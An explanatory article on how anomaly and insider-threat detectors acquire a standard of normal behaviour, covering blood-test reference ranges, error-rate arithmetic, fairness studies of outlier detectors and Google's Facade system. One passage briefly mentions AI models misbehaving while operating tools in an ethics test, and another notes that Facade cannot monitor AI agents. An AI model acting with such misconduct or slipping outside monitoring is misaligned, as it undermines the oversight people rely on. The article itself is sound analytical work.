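# How training shapes what anomaly and threat detectors treat as normal

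## How a detector acquires its idea of normal behaviour

Anomaly detection uses statistics and machine learning to find observations that look unlike the rest. Banks use it to spot stolen cards, network engineers to spot intruders, and factories to spot machines about to fail. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". The definition doesn't specify where that concept comes from, so somebody has to supply it, and their choice affects who comes under suspicion.

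A detector is any system that scores behaviour or content and flags whatever scores above a threshold. An anomaly detector flags what is unusual compared with a reference population, meaning the people, accounts, texts or software agents whose behaviour set its standard of normal. It needs no examples of wrongdoing to train on. A threat detector is any detector meant to find harmful behaviour, by whatever method. In practice the two overlap a good deal, because organisations often use unusualness as a rough proxy for harm. Ruff and colleagues mention a business traveller who sets off a login warning by checking email from a hotel computer abroad, which is unusual but harmless.

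### From behaviour to a flag

A detector works on features, which are measurable quantities chosen by its designers. For a login, these might be the hour, the country, the device and the number of failed attempts. A model then turns the features into one number, the score. In Ruff and colleagues' version, normal behaviour follows a probability distribution, and the score rises as an observation becomes less probable under it. Other detectors compress each observation and then reconstruct it. A model trained on ordinary cases reconstructs them well and unusual ones badly, so the error can serve as the score.

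The threshold turns the score into a yes or no. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) illustrates this with an instrument measuring a true value of 100. Its errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1, so about 95% of readings fall between 98 and 102. One can call that range normal, but someone has to choose both the curve and the range.

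A common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average. *Data-Driven Construction of Data Center Graph of Things for Anomaly Detection* (2020) applies this rule to sensor readings but warns that it works only if the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, which for some sensors they do not. The ship-tracking detector in *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) sets its threshold at five standard deviations above the average error in its training data, calculated separately for each context. A lower threshold catches more harmful events but also raises more false alarms. Ruff and colleagues suggest that this can be a good trade-off in fraud detection or medicine, where a miss can have serious consequences, and a bad one in systems that monitor large streams of data.

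The separate contexts matter as much as the number of standard deviations. In another example from Ruff and colleagues, a mean daily temperature below freezing would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but unremarkable in the Antarctic, because the same reading is compared with what is usual for each place.

### Where the standard comes from

A detector's idea of normal most commonly comes from the statistics of a reference population, and a blood test is probably the most familiar example. A laboratory measures healthy people, sets aside the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of results, and treats the rest as the normal range. Barouqa, Ashfaq and colleagues (2026) follow this procedure in *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts*. The British range for neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection, is 2.0 to 7.5 billion per litre and is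 based on patients of European ancestry. Many people of African ancestry and some of Middle Eastern ancestry have the Duffy-null genotype, a gene variant that protects against one form of malaria and lowers the number of neutrophils in the blood.

In *The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection*, Legge, Christensen and colleagues (2020) studied a British sample of about 466,000 people with neutrophil counts. Of those with the genotype, 21% fell below the lower limit of the standard range, against 1.6% of everyone else. The genotype was not associated with more infections. Among Black African and Caribbean participants, those with it had infections at 0.96 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.13). Counts below 1.5 billion per litre were too rare in the Duffy-null group for firm conclusions, but about three-quarters of the group's low results were above that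 level. These false alarms matter because a low count can rule a patient out of chemotherapy or treatment with the antipsychotic drug clozapine.

The pattern reverses at the upper limit, which only 0.2% of Duffy-null participants exceeded, compared with 2.35% of the others. A rise in neutrophils that would put most people above the range may therefore leave a Duffy-null patient within it.

Misclassification also depends on where a laboratory sets the lower limit. Barouqa and colleagues cite a multinational study in which ordinary ranges misclassified 21.7% of Duffy-null participants in the United States, 26.0% in the United Kingdom, 27.9% in Namibia and 50.9% in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi figure is probably high partly because the local lower limit was 2.5 billion per litre, a quarter above the British one, according to *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia*.

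A standard of this kind is based on what was common, which was not necessarily harmless. If wrongdoing was going on while the designers collected their data, the detector will learn to treat it as normal. Ruff and colleagues call this contamination.

Detectors trained on labels from people do not have to equate rare with bad. When users mark emails as junk, for example, the filter looks for whatever separates those messages from the rest, so even a very common kind of message can count as junk. Content-moderation classifiers work similarly on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method, in which developers gather thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a written policy and train the classifier on them. The classifier is never given the policy as input, so it has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common,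 and it can also learn incidental features that they share. Labels are also expensive, since they may require a doctor or an engineer, and past examples of wrongdoing seldom cover every form it can take.

A language model can take its standard from values or instructions instead. For example, OpenAI proposes that a video-game forum could use a model to find posts about cheating. The forum's owner writes a policy in ordinary prose and gives it to the model with a post, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. If the owner rewrites the policy, the standard changes at once, without new labels.

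How the model applies the policy still depends on its training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of text. Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* gives the example of "The cat sat on the", which the model learns to continue with "mat" or "floor". After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues these adjustments with a smaller, chosen set of material, such as model answers, labelled cases or people's preferences between two responses. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, pretraining and later training change the weights, whereas a prompt affects only the call in which it appears.

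Pretraining also gives a detector a reference population against which to judge behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most training data comes from Western sources, and cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The study tested knowledge rather than detection, but a model with so little information about ordinary life in Ethiopia has little basis for judging what is unusual there.

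Fine-tuning can then push a model towards a particular set of values or norms, which is called "value-specific training". According to the same report, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which states the values it wants them to have. Claude uses the document to produce training material for later versions, including conversations, responses that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible responses. The company warns of a gap between its intentions and the models' behaviour.

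Such training can also affect behaviour in situations very different from those in the training material. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misconduct then fell to zero in a quite different test, where the model faced a dilemma itself while operating tools. This result concerns the model's own conduct. A model's judgement of other people's conduct may not shift as readily, though it would be surprising if the two were unconnected.

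Most working detectors mix these sources. OpenAI trained the internal predecessor of its policy-reading model by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, so its ability to apply a written policy also depends on labels. The company also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy.

### Counting the errors

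Imagine a company that runs one detector over three offices of 10,000 staff each, and later establishes beyond doubt who did harm.

| Office | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, not flagged | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 198 | 9,702 |
| East | 400 | 100 | 190 | 9,310 |
| South | 80 | 20 | 510 | 9,390 |

Five rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Meaning | North | East | South |
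|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all cases that really are harmful | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Flag rate | share of all cases that the detector flags | 2.8% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless cases that the detector flags | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| False discovery rate | share of flagged cases that are harmless | 71% | 32% | 86% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful cases that the detector fails to flag | 20% | 20% | 20% |

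People easily confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate, and the two can differ greatly. In the north office, the detector flags only 2% of harmless staff, yet 71% of the people it flags are harmless. Harmless staff outnumber harmful staff there by 99 to 1, so even 2% of them is more people than all the harmful staff combined. Any detector that looks for something rare will have the same problem.

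The east and south offices have the same flag rate, more than double that of the north, for opposite reasons. The east office has five times as much wrongdoing, and a harmless employee there runs the same risk of a flag as one in the north. In the south office wrongdoing is no more common than in the north, and a harmless employee runs about two and a half times the risk. Only the south office shows a detector that errs more on one group than on another. (The north and east offices have equal false positive and miss rates but unequal false discovery rates, a first sign that the measures of fairness built on these numbers can conflict.)

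Flag rates alone cannot distinguish the two situations. *FAIROD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) defines base rates and flag rates for each group in this way, and points out that the base rates are unknown because an anomaly detector has no record of who is really harmful. A company that investigates only the people its detector flagged can fill in two of the four columns of counts, but learns nothing about the harmful people it missed.

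### One threshold, three harmless groups

The south office's trouble can arise without biased labels or ill will. Suppose harmless people's scores in the reference population are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector flags scores above 3. It will flag 0.135% of these people, or about 1 in 740. Suppose a second group is equally harmless, but its scores average one point higher, perhaps because its members work nights or their jobs involve unusual files. If their scores are also normally distributed with the same spread, the threshold is only two standard deviations above their average, and the detector flags 2.28% of them, or about 1 in 44. That is about 17 times the rate for the reference population, though the difference in habits would be hard to notice in any one person.

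Raising the threshold to 5 almost eliminates false alarms in both groups, but it increases the ratio between them, making false alarms about 110 times as frequent in the second group as in the first. The exact ratios assume that scores follow a normal curve, and real scores often depart from it most at the extremes, where thresholds are set. The ratios mainly illustrate how quickly the effect of a modest shift can grow in the tail.

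A third harmless group has a mean score of -1. Its members look even more normal than the reference population, and the detector flags 0.003% of them, about 1 in 32,000. If wrongdoing adds three points to anybody's score, the detector also misses 84% of the wrongdoers in this group, compared with half of those in the reference population and 16% of those in the group with a mean of 1.

Both shifted groups consist of outsiders, people whose harmless behaviour differs from that of the reference population. Outsiders may attract more flags or fewer, depending on the direction of the difference. Duffy-null patients experience both, at opposite ends of a single blood test. Deleting ethnicity or religion from the data does little to help because location, income and occupation can carry much of the same information, as Deepak P and Abraham (2020) observe in *Fair Outlier Detection*. Since investigators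 have limited time, as Shekhar and colleagues note, time spent on one group's false alarms reduces the scrutiny of another.

The second group might have been a minority in the data from the start, or it might be new, such as staff from a merger, customers in another country, or programs doing work that people used to do. A change between the data used to build a detector and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. It can make even the reference population look abnormal. If everyone starts working from home and every score rises by one point, the whole company has 17 times as many false alarms. Ruff and colleagues give more ordinary causes, such as a change of lighting or recording equipment from a different manufacturer.

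When a detector flags outsiders more or less often than the population that set its standard, how much of the gap reflects a real difference in harm, and how much comes from the standard itself? This question arises in insider-threat detection, welfare-fraud screening, content moderation and the monitoring of AI agents (software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools).

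## Outlier detectors tested on two simulated groups

Real records seldom show which of the people a detector flagged were harmless, so it is hard to explain a gap between two groups from records alone. In a simulation, the experimenters decide who is harmful. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, created an artificial population of two groups, A and B, with 1,000 members each and the same share of offenders, either 5% or 10%. They then altered the data on group B in one way at a time and compared how four outlier detectors treated the two groups. (Outlier detection is another name for anomaly detection.)

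Each simulated person has fifteen features. Five are incriminating, meaning that offenders differ from everyone else on them. Five are proxies, which differ between the groups but carry no information about harm, as a postcode might. The last five are noise. In one version of the data the offenders cluster together, like members of a fraud ring, and in another they scatter, each with unusually variable values on a few incriminating features. Ding and colleagues call a detector fair if only the incriminating features affect whom it flags.

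The experimenters used the true labels to find settings that worked well for every detector except Isolation Forest, which ran on its default settings. This favours the tuned detectors, because a company without labels could not choose settings this way. The experimenters also made each detector flag exactly as many people as there were offenders, so an extra flag in one group always meant one fewer in the other.

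### How the four detectors score a point

Local Outlier Factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It finds the point's *k* nearest neighbours, where the user chooses *k*, and averages the distances to them. To steady the result, it treats each neighbour as at least as far away as that neighbour's own *k*th-nearest point. The point's local density is one divided by this average distance. The score is the neighbours' average density divided by the point's own, so an ordinary point scores about 1, and a point with half its neighbours' average density scores 2.

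The scores depend heavily on *k*. If 100 offenders form a tight cluster and *k* is 50, each offender's neighbours are all offenders. Their surroundings look evenly crowded, so they score about 1, like anybody else, an effect statisticians call masking. The comparison includes harmless people outside the cluster only when *k* exceeds the cluster's size.

Isolation Forest picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of it, and repeats this on each side until every point is separated from the rest. Unusual points tend to take fewer cuts to separate. In this study the detector built 100 sequences of cuts, each on a sample of 256 points, and turned a point's average number of cuts, *h*, into the score 2^(−*h*/*c*). The constant *c* depends on the sample size and is about 10.2 for 256 points. A point that takes five cuts on average scores 0.71, and one that takes fifteen scores 0.36.

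The third detector is a deep autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs each person's features. Each person's score is the squared reconstruction error, and training minimises the sum of these errors over the whole population.

FairOD, the detector that Shekhar and colleagues proposed, starts from an autoencoder and adds two fairness terms to the quantity that training minimises:

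loss = α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × parity penalty + γ × ranking penalty

The user sets the weights α (between 0 and 1) and γ (above 0). The parity penalty is the absolute correlation between people's scores and their group membership, which is zero when neither group tends to score higher. A detector could keep this penalty low by flagging people at random, which Shekhar and colleagues call "laziness". The ranking penalty guards against this. It grows as the order of scores within each group departs from the order an ordinary autoencoder gives, especially near the top. FairOD uses group membership only during training, so it can later score people without knowing their group.

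### What each distortion did

Ding and colleagues deleted up to 80% of group B at random, or up to 80% of only its offenders. In other runs, they widened the spread of B's measurements, or made up to 40% of its members look more like group A by giving them some of A's proxy features.

| Change to group B | Local Outlier Factor | Isolation Forest | Autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer members | More false alarms in A | Many more false alarms in B | More false alarms in B | No notable gap |
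| Fewer recorded offenders | B's flags more often false | B's flags more often false | B's flags more often false | B's flags more often false |
| Noisier measurement, clustered offenders | Little gap | Slightly more false alarms in B | Little gap | Little gap |
| Noisier measurement, scattered offenders | More false alarms in B | More false alarms in B | More false alarms in B | More false alarms in B |
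| Disguised membership | Many more false alarms in B | Slightly more false alarms in B | More false alarms in B | More false alarms in B |

Deleting members of a group widens the gaps between those who remain. Random cuts are more likely to fall in wider gaps, so Isolation Forest separated the remaining members of B quickly and flagged many who were harmless. With clustered offenders, it also lost more overall accuracy than any other detector. The autoencoder made the same error less severely and for a different reason. If A has 1,000 members and B has 200, reducing each member's error by one unit lowers the total five times as much in A as in B, so training favours A. In *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attribute autoencoders' high error rates for small groups to the same imbalance.

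Shekhar and colleagues had already shown this pattern in simulated data. As they made one of two equal groups, B, smaller relative to the other, A, B's scores rose and the detector flagged it comparatively more often. The pattern did not hold for Local Outlier Factor, which judges each point only against its neighbours. As B thinned out, its offenders stood out less from the harmless people around them. B's flag rate fell, and more of the flags went to harmless members of A.

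Deleting only offenders barely changed the detectors' overall accuracy, but it raised the false discovery rate in B relative to A for all four. FairOD fails here because it aims for equal flag rates. At the strongest setting, A has 100 offenders among 1,000 people and B has 20 among 920. A detector that flags 120 people at equal rates must flag about 62 in A and 58 in B. Even if it ranks everyone perfectly within each group, 38 of the 58 flagged in B are harmless, and it misses 38 offenders in A.

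Noisier measurement did little harm when the offenders clustered, because a separate cluster is easy to find even when it is loose. When the offenders were scattered, the noise moved harmless members of B to the edges of the data, where the offenders also were. The effect can be large. With the normal curves and the threshold of 3 used earlier, a group with the same average score as the reference population but 1.5 times the spread would have about 17 times as many false alarms.

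Ding and colleagues added up to 8 points to group B's incriminating features, imitating records that overstate a group's wrongdoing, as arrest counts can. This shift in the average was harmless in their experiment provided that the groups were far enough apart on the proxy features, because B formed a second cluster of normal points. That protection depends on the data including many members of B. A detector trained on A alone would have no second cluster to compare B's members with.

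Disguised membership split group B into many small subgroups, each resembling A in some features and B in others. Local Outlier Factor treated these subgroups as clusters of outliers, and beyond a certain level of disguise it stopped flagging anyone in A. Isolation Forest performed much better because some of its cuts fall on the incriminating features, which the disguise does not affect, and those cuts still separate offenders from everyone else. No detector was best in every case, so an organisation would need to know what was wrong with its data to choose well.

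### Differences that cleaner data would leave in place

Ding and colleagues' main claim is that better records alone would not solve the problem, because natural differences between groups can produce the same patterns in the data as faulty collection does. Incomes may be more spread out in one group than in another. First names may be more varied, which mattered in 2011 when Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block users with uncommon names, assuming they were fake. A category such as "Asian" or "Hispanic" covers many distinct populations, much like the fragments that disguise created in the simulation.

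The claim can be worked through for Local Outlier Factor. Ding and colleagues assume evenly spaced points and two groups that are well apart. For an offender in a cluster smaller than *k*, their expression for the expected score then simplifies to

score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × (*g* ÷ *d*)

where *s* is the size of the cluster divided by *k*, *g* is the distance between the cluster and the harmless crowd, and *d* is the usual spacing between people within the crowd. Suppose that both groups have 1,000 members and 100 clustered offenders, that *k* is 200, and that the distance *g* is 6. If people in A are 2 apart, A's offenders score 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If people in B are naturally more varied and are 4 apart, B's offenders score only 1.25. At a spacing of 6 they score 1 and become indistinguishable from everybody else. Nobody has mismeasured anything, yet the detector finds A's offenders and misses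 B's.

The same formula applies to a small, harmless subgroup that is separate from the rest of its group. If the subgroup has 50 members, with the same spacing as A and the same distance of 6 from anyone outside it, each member scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, which is higher than the score of A's actual offenders.

The proofs cover only Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest, and they assume evenly spaced data, which real data never is. The evidence on base rates is more direct. Ding and colleagues reran the simulation with groups that truly differed in their share of offenders, and the results resembled those from deleting offenders. The study uses simple artificial data with one distortion at a time, so it doesn't show how large these effects are in any working system. But the central argument depends little on their size. A detector receives only numbers, so it cannot distinguish a wide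 spread caused by a bad instrument from one caused by ordinary human variety. Cleaner data would help when the cause is a bad instrument.

Deepak P and Abraham reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that a model of mainstream behaviour risks being partly a model of the majority's identity, because most of the behaviour it learns from is the majority's. Their example is a dataset that is 75% male, as records from a police force might be, with a distance measure that treats people of the same gender as more alike. If a man and a woman behave equally oddly, the man's nearest neighbours are mostly men, so they lie close to him. The woman's nearest neighbours are a mixture of men and women, because the dataset has fewer women, so they lie further away. Local Outlier Factor therefore gives her the higher score.

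They also describe the reverse. Designers may tune a distance measure so that men and women mix evenly but forget about smaller gender minorities, who end up packed together in one region of the data. Because that cluster is dense, Local Outlier Factor rates its members as ordinary and misses the real outliers among them.

### Photographs of faces

Photographs can show whether such gaps appear outside simulations, but not whether the flags are correct, since a portrait contains no offence to detect. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, ran two detectors on about 63,000 portraits from two collections, one of celebrities in the arts and one of a wider range of public figures. One detector was an autoencoder. The other, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map every image close to a central point and scores each image by its distance from that point. The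 portraits carry tags such as "male", "beard" or "wearing hat", and for each tag the researchers compared the flag rates of people with and without it by dividing the higher rate by the lower.

The ratio was below 1.2 for more than 70% of the 222 combinations of tag, collection and detector. Large gaps were mostly specific to one combination. For the beard tag, the ratio was about 3.2 with the autoencoder on the celebrity collection, but only 1.3 with Deep SVDD on the same images and less than 1.1 with either detector on the other collection. Fewer than 2% of the tags showed unfair treatment throughout. The average gap was larger on the celebrity collection (1.4 against 1.13), probably because training on a narrower range of people narrows what a detector treats as a normal face.

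The problem looked starker in an earlier study by Zhang and Davidson. Of the 32 celebrity portraits that their detector ranked as most abnormal, 20 were of men, compared with 11 of the 32 it ranked as most normal. In the later, larger test, the ratio between men and women in the celebrity collection was only 1.12 with the autoencoder and 1.16 with Deep SVDD. For people tagged as Black in the other collection, the ratios were 1.12 and 1.35, respectively.

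Livanos and Davidson also measured how strongly four factors correlated with unfairness. The difficulty of compressing a group's images had the strongest correlation, and the group's rarity had the weakest. This fits the simulations reasonably well, where a group's small size mattered through its effect on density or on training, and could even lower the group's flag rate.

### What the fairness-aware detectors gain and lose

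Shekhar and colleagues tested FairOD on both real and simulated data. They sampled each dataset to make 5% of each group count as outliers, so unequal flag rates cannot reflect unequal base rates. These are the flag rates for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Larger group, smaller group | Ordinary autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Groups that differ on a feature unrelated to harm | 2.6%, 12.8% | 5.0%, 5.0% |
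| Abusive tweets | Mainstream dialect, African-American dialect | 3.7%, 10.2% | 4.9%, 5.3% |
| Credit-card defaults in Taiwan | Over 25, 25 and under | 4.5%, 6.4% | 4.7%, 6.6% |

FairOD removed nearly all of the gap on the simulated data and the tweets, but almost none on the credit data. The credit result doesn't fit well with Shekhar and colleagues' description of the method as consistently achieving parity. FairOD lost little accuracy overall. On the simulated data, average precision (a measure of how highly real outliers are ranked, with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.58 to 0.76 in the smaller group and fell from 0.88 to 0.82 in the larger.

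FairOD did much worse in tests by Wu and colleagues, who ran several detectors on images of handwritten digits from two sources, one much better represented than the other. Each detector flagged 1,200 images. Only 152 of FairOD's flags were real anomalies, and its false discovery rate was 88% in the larger group and 84% in the smaller. Those rates are nearly equal because the detector did badly on both groups. Another fairness-aware method, FairSVDD, found 490 anomalies, but 74% of its flags in the smaller group were false, compared with 31% in the larger.

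Wu and colleagues' detector, FairAD, gives the smaller group's reconstruction error a separate weight during training and makes the compressed versions of the two groups' data more similar. It found 877 anomalies, with false discovery rates of 22% and 37%. Because Wu and colleagues designed FairAD, they had an incentive to choose a test that suited it, and digits are very different from fraud data. Still, the comparison shows why a gap between groups means little without the error rates for each group.

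FairLOF, Deepak P and Abraham's modification of Local Outlier Factor, shortens the measured distances for people whose neighbours mostly belong to other groups, or lengthens them where the original method flags the majority too often. On four real datasets, replacing roughly 5% of the flagged people brought the group make-up of the flagged list about 30% closer, on average, to that of the whole population. Strengthening the correction could reduce the improvement, which fell from 54% to 14% on a survey about Wikipedia in universities.

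Deepak P and Abraham had no labels for who was an outlier, so they measured quality only by agreement with the original method. Their figures cannot show whether FairLOF replaced false alarms with real outliers or the reverse. FairLOF also has to use each person's group to score them, which Shekhar and colleagues point out is unlawful in some fields, such as employment.

### When rarity is a guide to harm

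Organisations use these detectors to find harm, with rarity as a proxy. A detector that flags members of a small group because they are unusual is working correctly as an algorithm, but this justifies the group's higher flag rate only to the extent that rarity and harm are correlated. The same limit applies to the argument that equalising the rates would make the detector less effective.

In the tweet data, the detectors barely separated abusive tweets from harmless ones. The ordinary autoencoder flagged tweets in African-American dialect 2.75 times as often as those in mainstream dialect, although the same share of each was abusive. Given one abusive and one harmless tweet at random, it scored the abusive one higher only 57% of the time in mainstream dialect and 55% in African-American dialect, where chance would give 50%. It was mostly detecting something unusual other than abuse. FairOD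 scored 57% in both dialects, so it mainly spread the burden of a poor detector more evenly.

A detector can treat one group badly even when rarity tracks harm well. On the simulated data in the table, the corresponding figures for the ordinary autoencoder were 96% in the larger group and 92% in the smaller, yet it flagged the smaller group nearly five times as often. One of the two features separated offenders from everyone else, and the other mostly separated the groups. Only rarity on the first feature was good evidence of offending, but the detector added both into one score.

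The reply is stronger when base rates differ. Ding and colleagues accept that penalising groups at different rates may be appropriate when there is evidence that they offend at different rates. Deepak P and Abraham disagree. They appeal to luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of things they did not choose, and conclude that groups should share the inconvenience of being flagged in proportion to their size, whatever their base rates. In the example with 100 and 20 offenders, however, equal flag rates meant more false alarms for the group with fewer offenders.

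Shekhar and colleagues set a minimum standard that avoids part of this dispute. The people a detector flags should be harmful more often than people picked at random. Applying this standard to each group separately would reveal a detector that finds offenders in one group but only unusual people in another. An organisation can run this check only if it also investigates some people the detector did not flag.

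## Google's insider-threat detector and the evidence on who is flagged

An insider threat is a person who misuses legitimate access to an organisation's files and systems, for example by copying confidential documents before leaving for a rival. Many employers look for such people by running detectors over staff activity logs, but few publish how the detectors work. Google did so in *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a detector it has used since 2018. The detector covers more than 100,000 employees, plus temporary staff, vendors and contractors.

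### How Facade scores an event

Facade scores events, where an event is one employee opening one resource, such as a document, a database table or an internal website. It represents the employee and the resource mainly as lists of people. The employee's list contains the people who share meetings, code reviews, a manager or a budget with them, and Facade adds the employee's type of job and length of service. The resource's list contains everyone who has opened it recently, weighted by how often. Facade does not use what a document says or whether the employee read or changed it.

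One neural network turns the employee's description, which Kantchelian and colleagues call the context, into a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction in space. Another network does the same for the resource. The score is the cosine distance between the two vectors, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. An engineer who opens a design document that her team reads every day should score near 0, and a payroll clerk who opens it should score much higher.

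The networks learn without any examples of attacks. Google trains them on a year of logged events, about 10 billion after removing repetition, which it assumes are harmless. The training program creates suspicious events by mismatching real ones. If Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a blueprint, it adds one event in which Alice opens the blueprint and another in which Bob opens the budget. The networks learn to move the vectors within each real pair closer together and those within each invented pair further apart.

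Facade therefore treats whatever Google's workforce did in the past year as normal. To test how much unnoticed wrongdoing in that data would matter, Kantchelian and colleagues copied simulated attacks into the training data as if they were ordinary work. Facade could still find some of the attacks with up to four copies of each in the data, but with 256 copies it did worse than chance.

They also prove that a perfectly trained version would rank events by a quantity called lift:

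lift = P(resource and context together) ÷ (P(resource) × P(context))

Accesses with lower lift get higher scores. If a file accounts for 1 in 10,000 of all accesses in a company, but 1 in 100 of those by payroll staff and 1 in a million of those by engineers, its lift is 100 for payroll staff and 0.01 for engineers. Facade should therefore give a high score only when an engineer opens it. Dividing by P(context) keeps an employee from getting a high score merely for having a rare job. Kantchelian and colleagues conclude that people with uncommon contexts are "not unfairly highlighted".

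### What the reported error rates measure

Google needs very low error rates because it has so many events to check. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 million daily events produces 10,000 alerts a day, far more than a security team can read. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021) is a case study of another detector, a commercial AI product that produced 130,000 alerts in a month for three or four analysts, or 1,500 to 2,000 each per working day. The alerts were ranked by confidence, but the analysts were unsure whether the top ones were worrying or just the most unusual. They preferred alerts based on written policies.

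For Facade, Kantchelian and colleagues report a false positive rate as low as 0.0003% for single events and below 0.01% for attackers. To measure this, they asked fifteen volunteers to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for a new device or unpublished AI research. The volunteers were all full-time employees, and most were software engineers. Investigators traced 980 logged events to these simulated attacks. The researchers then ranked events from across the company by score and worked out how far down the list an analyst would have to read before reaching an attack. Because attacks are rare, the share of events the analyst reads is almost the same as the false positive rate.

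The 0.0003% figure is the position of the highest-ranked attack event. At that threshold, Facade catches 1 of the 980 attack events. One may be enough, since it can start an investigation that uncovers the rest. But with 10 billion events a year, even 0.0003% comes to about 80 flags a day. Detecting three of the four kinds of attack required reading 1 event in 10,000, or about 2,700 a day, which Kantchelian and colleagues consider too expensive.

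They therefore also tested a version that ranks people. It groups each person's events from the past seven days by similarity and adds up the highest score from each group, so someone who does several different odd things ranks above someone who repeats one. Analysts audit the ten highest-ranked people each day, skipping anyone they audited in the past week. These audits, which cover less than 0.01% of the workforce each day, found three or four of the fifteen attackers. Two weeks of audits would cover about 140 people, so roughly 97% of them would not be among the attackers.

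Even when the false positive rate is this low, it can differ greatly between groups, because the few false alarms may keep flagging the same people. Kantchelian and colleagues note that a person's rank tends to persist from one day to the next, so they skip people who were recently audited. A harmless employee whose work always looks unusual could return to the top of the list as soon as the week is over.

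### Employees with few similar colleagues

Even a well-trained model makes occasional mistakes, and among billions of events those mistakes crowd the top of the ranking. Facade filters out some of them by dropping a high-scoring event if a set number of other people, with contexts similar to the employee's, opened similar resources. Kantchelian and colleagues reason that coworkers who do the same thing at about the same time probably share a business reason, and that an attacker would find it much harder to compromise several people than one.

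The filter made no noticeable difference for documents. For database tables, it nearly halved the share of events analysts had to read before finding an attack, and for requests to internal websites and services, it cut that share by a factor of more than 20.

Kantchelian and colleagues do not report which employees benefit from the filter, but its design suggests that it cannot help those with too few similar colleagues. If it requires three, for example, an employee who has only two can never have a harmless event dropped. For web and service requests, a twentyfold cut means that the filter removes about 95% of the harmless events that rank above the attack. The remaining 5% would come disproportionately from the employees it cannot help, such as the only archivist in the company or a member of a two-person regional office. Nobody has published a test of this inference.

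The result about lift is a partial defence, but it assumes unlimited data. Imagine a harmless task that comes up once in every 10,000 events. Fifty people with the same job and 1,000 logged events each will have done it about five times in the training data. Somebody who is alone in a job, with the same 1,000 events, has probably never done it, so the first occasion may look like one of the invented mismatches. The networks can generalise from similar jobs, which should narrow the difference without necessarily closing it. (Small groups also attracted extra false alarms from some of the detectors in the simulations described earlier.)

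The effect on new joiners is harder to predict. They have a manager and a budget from the first day but few meetings or code reviews, so Facade has less data on them. But length of service is one of its inputs, so it may learn that newcomers open many unfamiliar files. People who join a large team together can also count as the similar colleagues that the filter checks for. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that Facade can score new users without retraining, but do not report a separate error rate for this group.

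The same design makes some wrongdoers harder to catch. If several members of a large team misuse the same records, the filter may remove the evidence against all of them. Facade also cannot detect people who misuse files they work with as part of their job, which Kantchelian and colleagues call its main limitation. It does not apply to AI agents either, because they have no meetings or managers that it could use to describe them.

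### Why figures on disparities are missing

According to Kantchelian and colleagues, Google checks Facade for bias by testing whether certain categories of employees are over-represented in the final results, and confirms that they are not. Google shares the method with its staff, but the paper names no categories and gives no figures. This kind of check compares flag rates rather than false positive rates.

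No public study appears to give flag rates or false positive rates by nationality, ethnicity, disability or working pattern for an insider-threat detector in real use. Secrecy is one reason. Google will not release Facade's training data, and it discloses how many people the data covers only to within a factor of 100 because it keeps the number of its contractors confidential.

In *Validating an insider threat detection system*, Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues at Oxford came closer than most to an outside test. They ran their own detector on 2014 file-access logs from a multinational technology company with 16,000 employees, one of whom had admitted to an insider attack. Over two months it produced 129,797 alerts on 4,129 people, about a quarter of the staff. The researchers link this number to employees' changing working hours. The known insider stood out by setting off twelve alerts in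 one day, while flagged employees averaged about half an alert a day. Ranked by severity alone, the insider's alerts would have fallen below 42,420 others.

Agrafiotis and colleagues blame false alarms on a mistaken baseline for normal behavior. They suggest that research staff, whose hours and file use vary widely, need a baseline that adapts to those changes, and that sales staff may look suspicious because they handle far more email than software developers do. They could not test whether these departments were flagged more often, because the company ran the software, gave them only summary statistics, and did not let them see the file that matched employees to roles.

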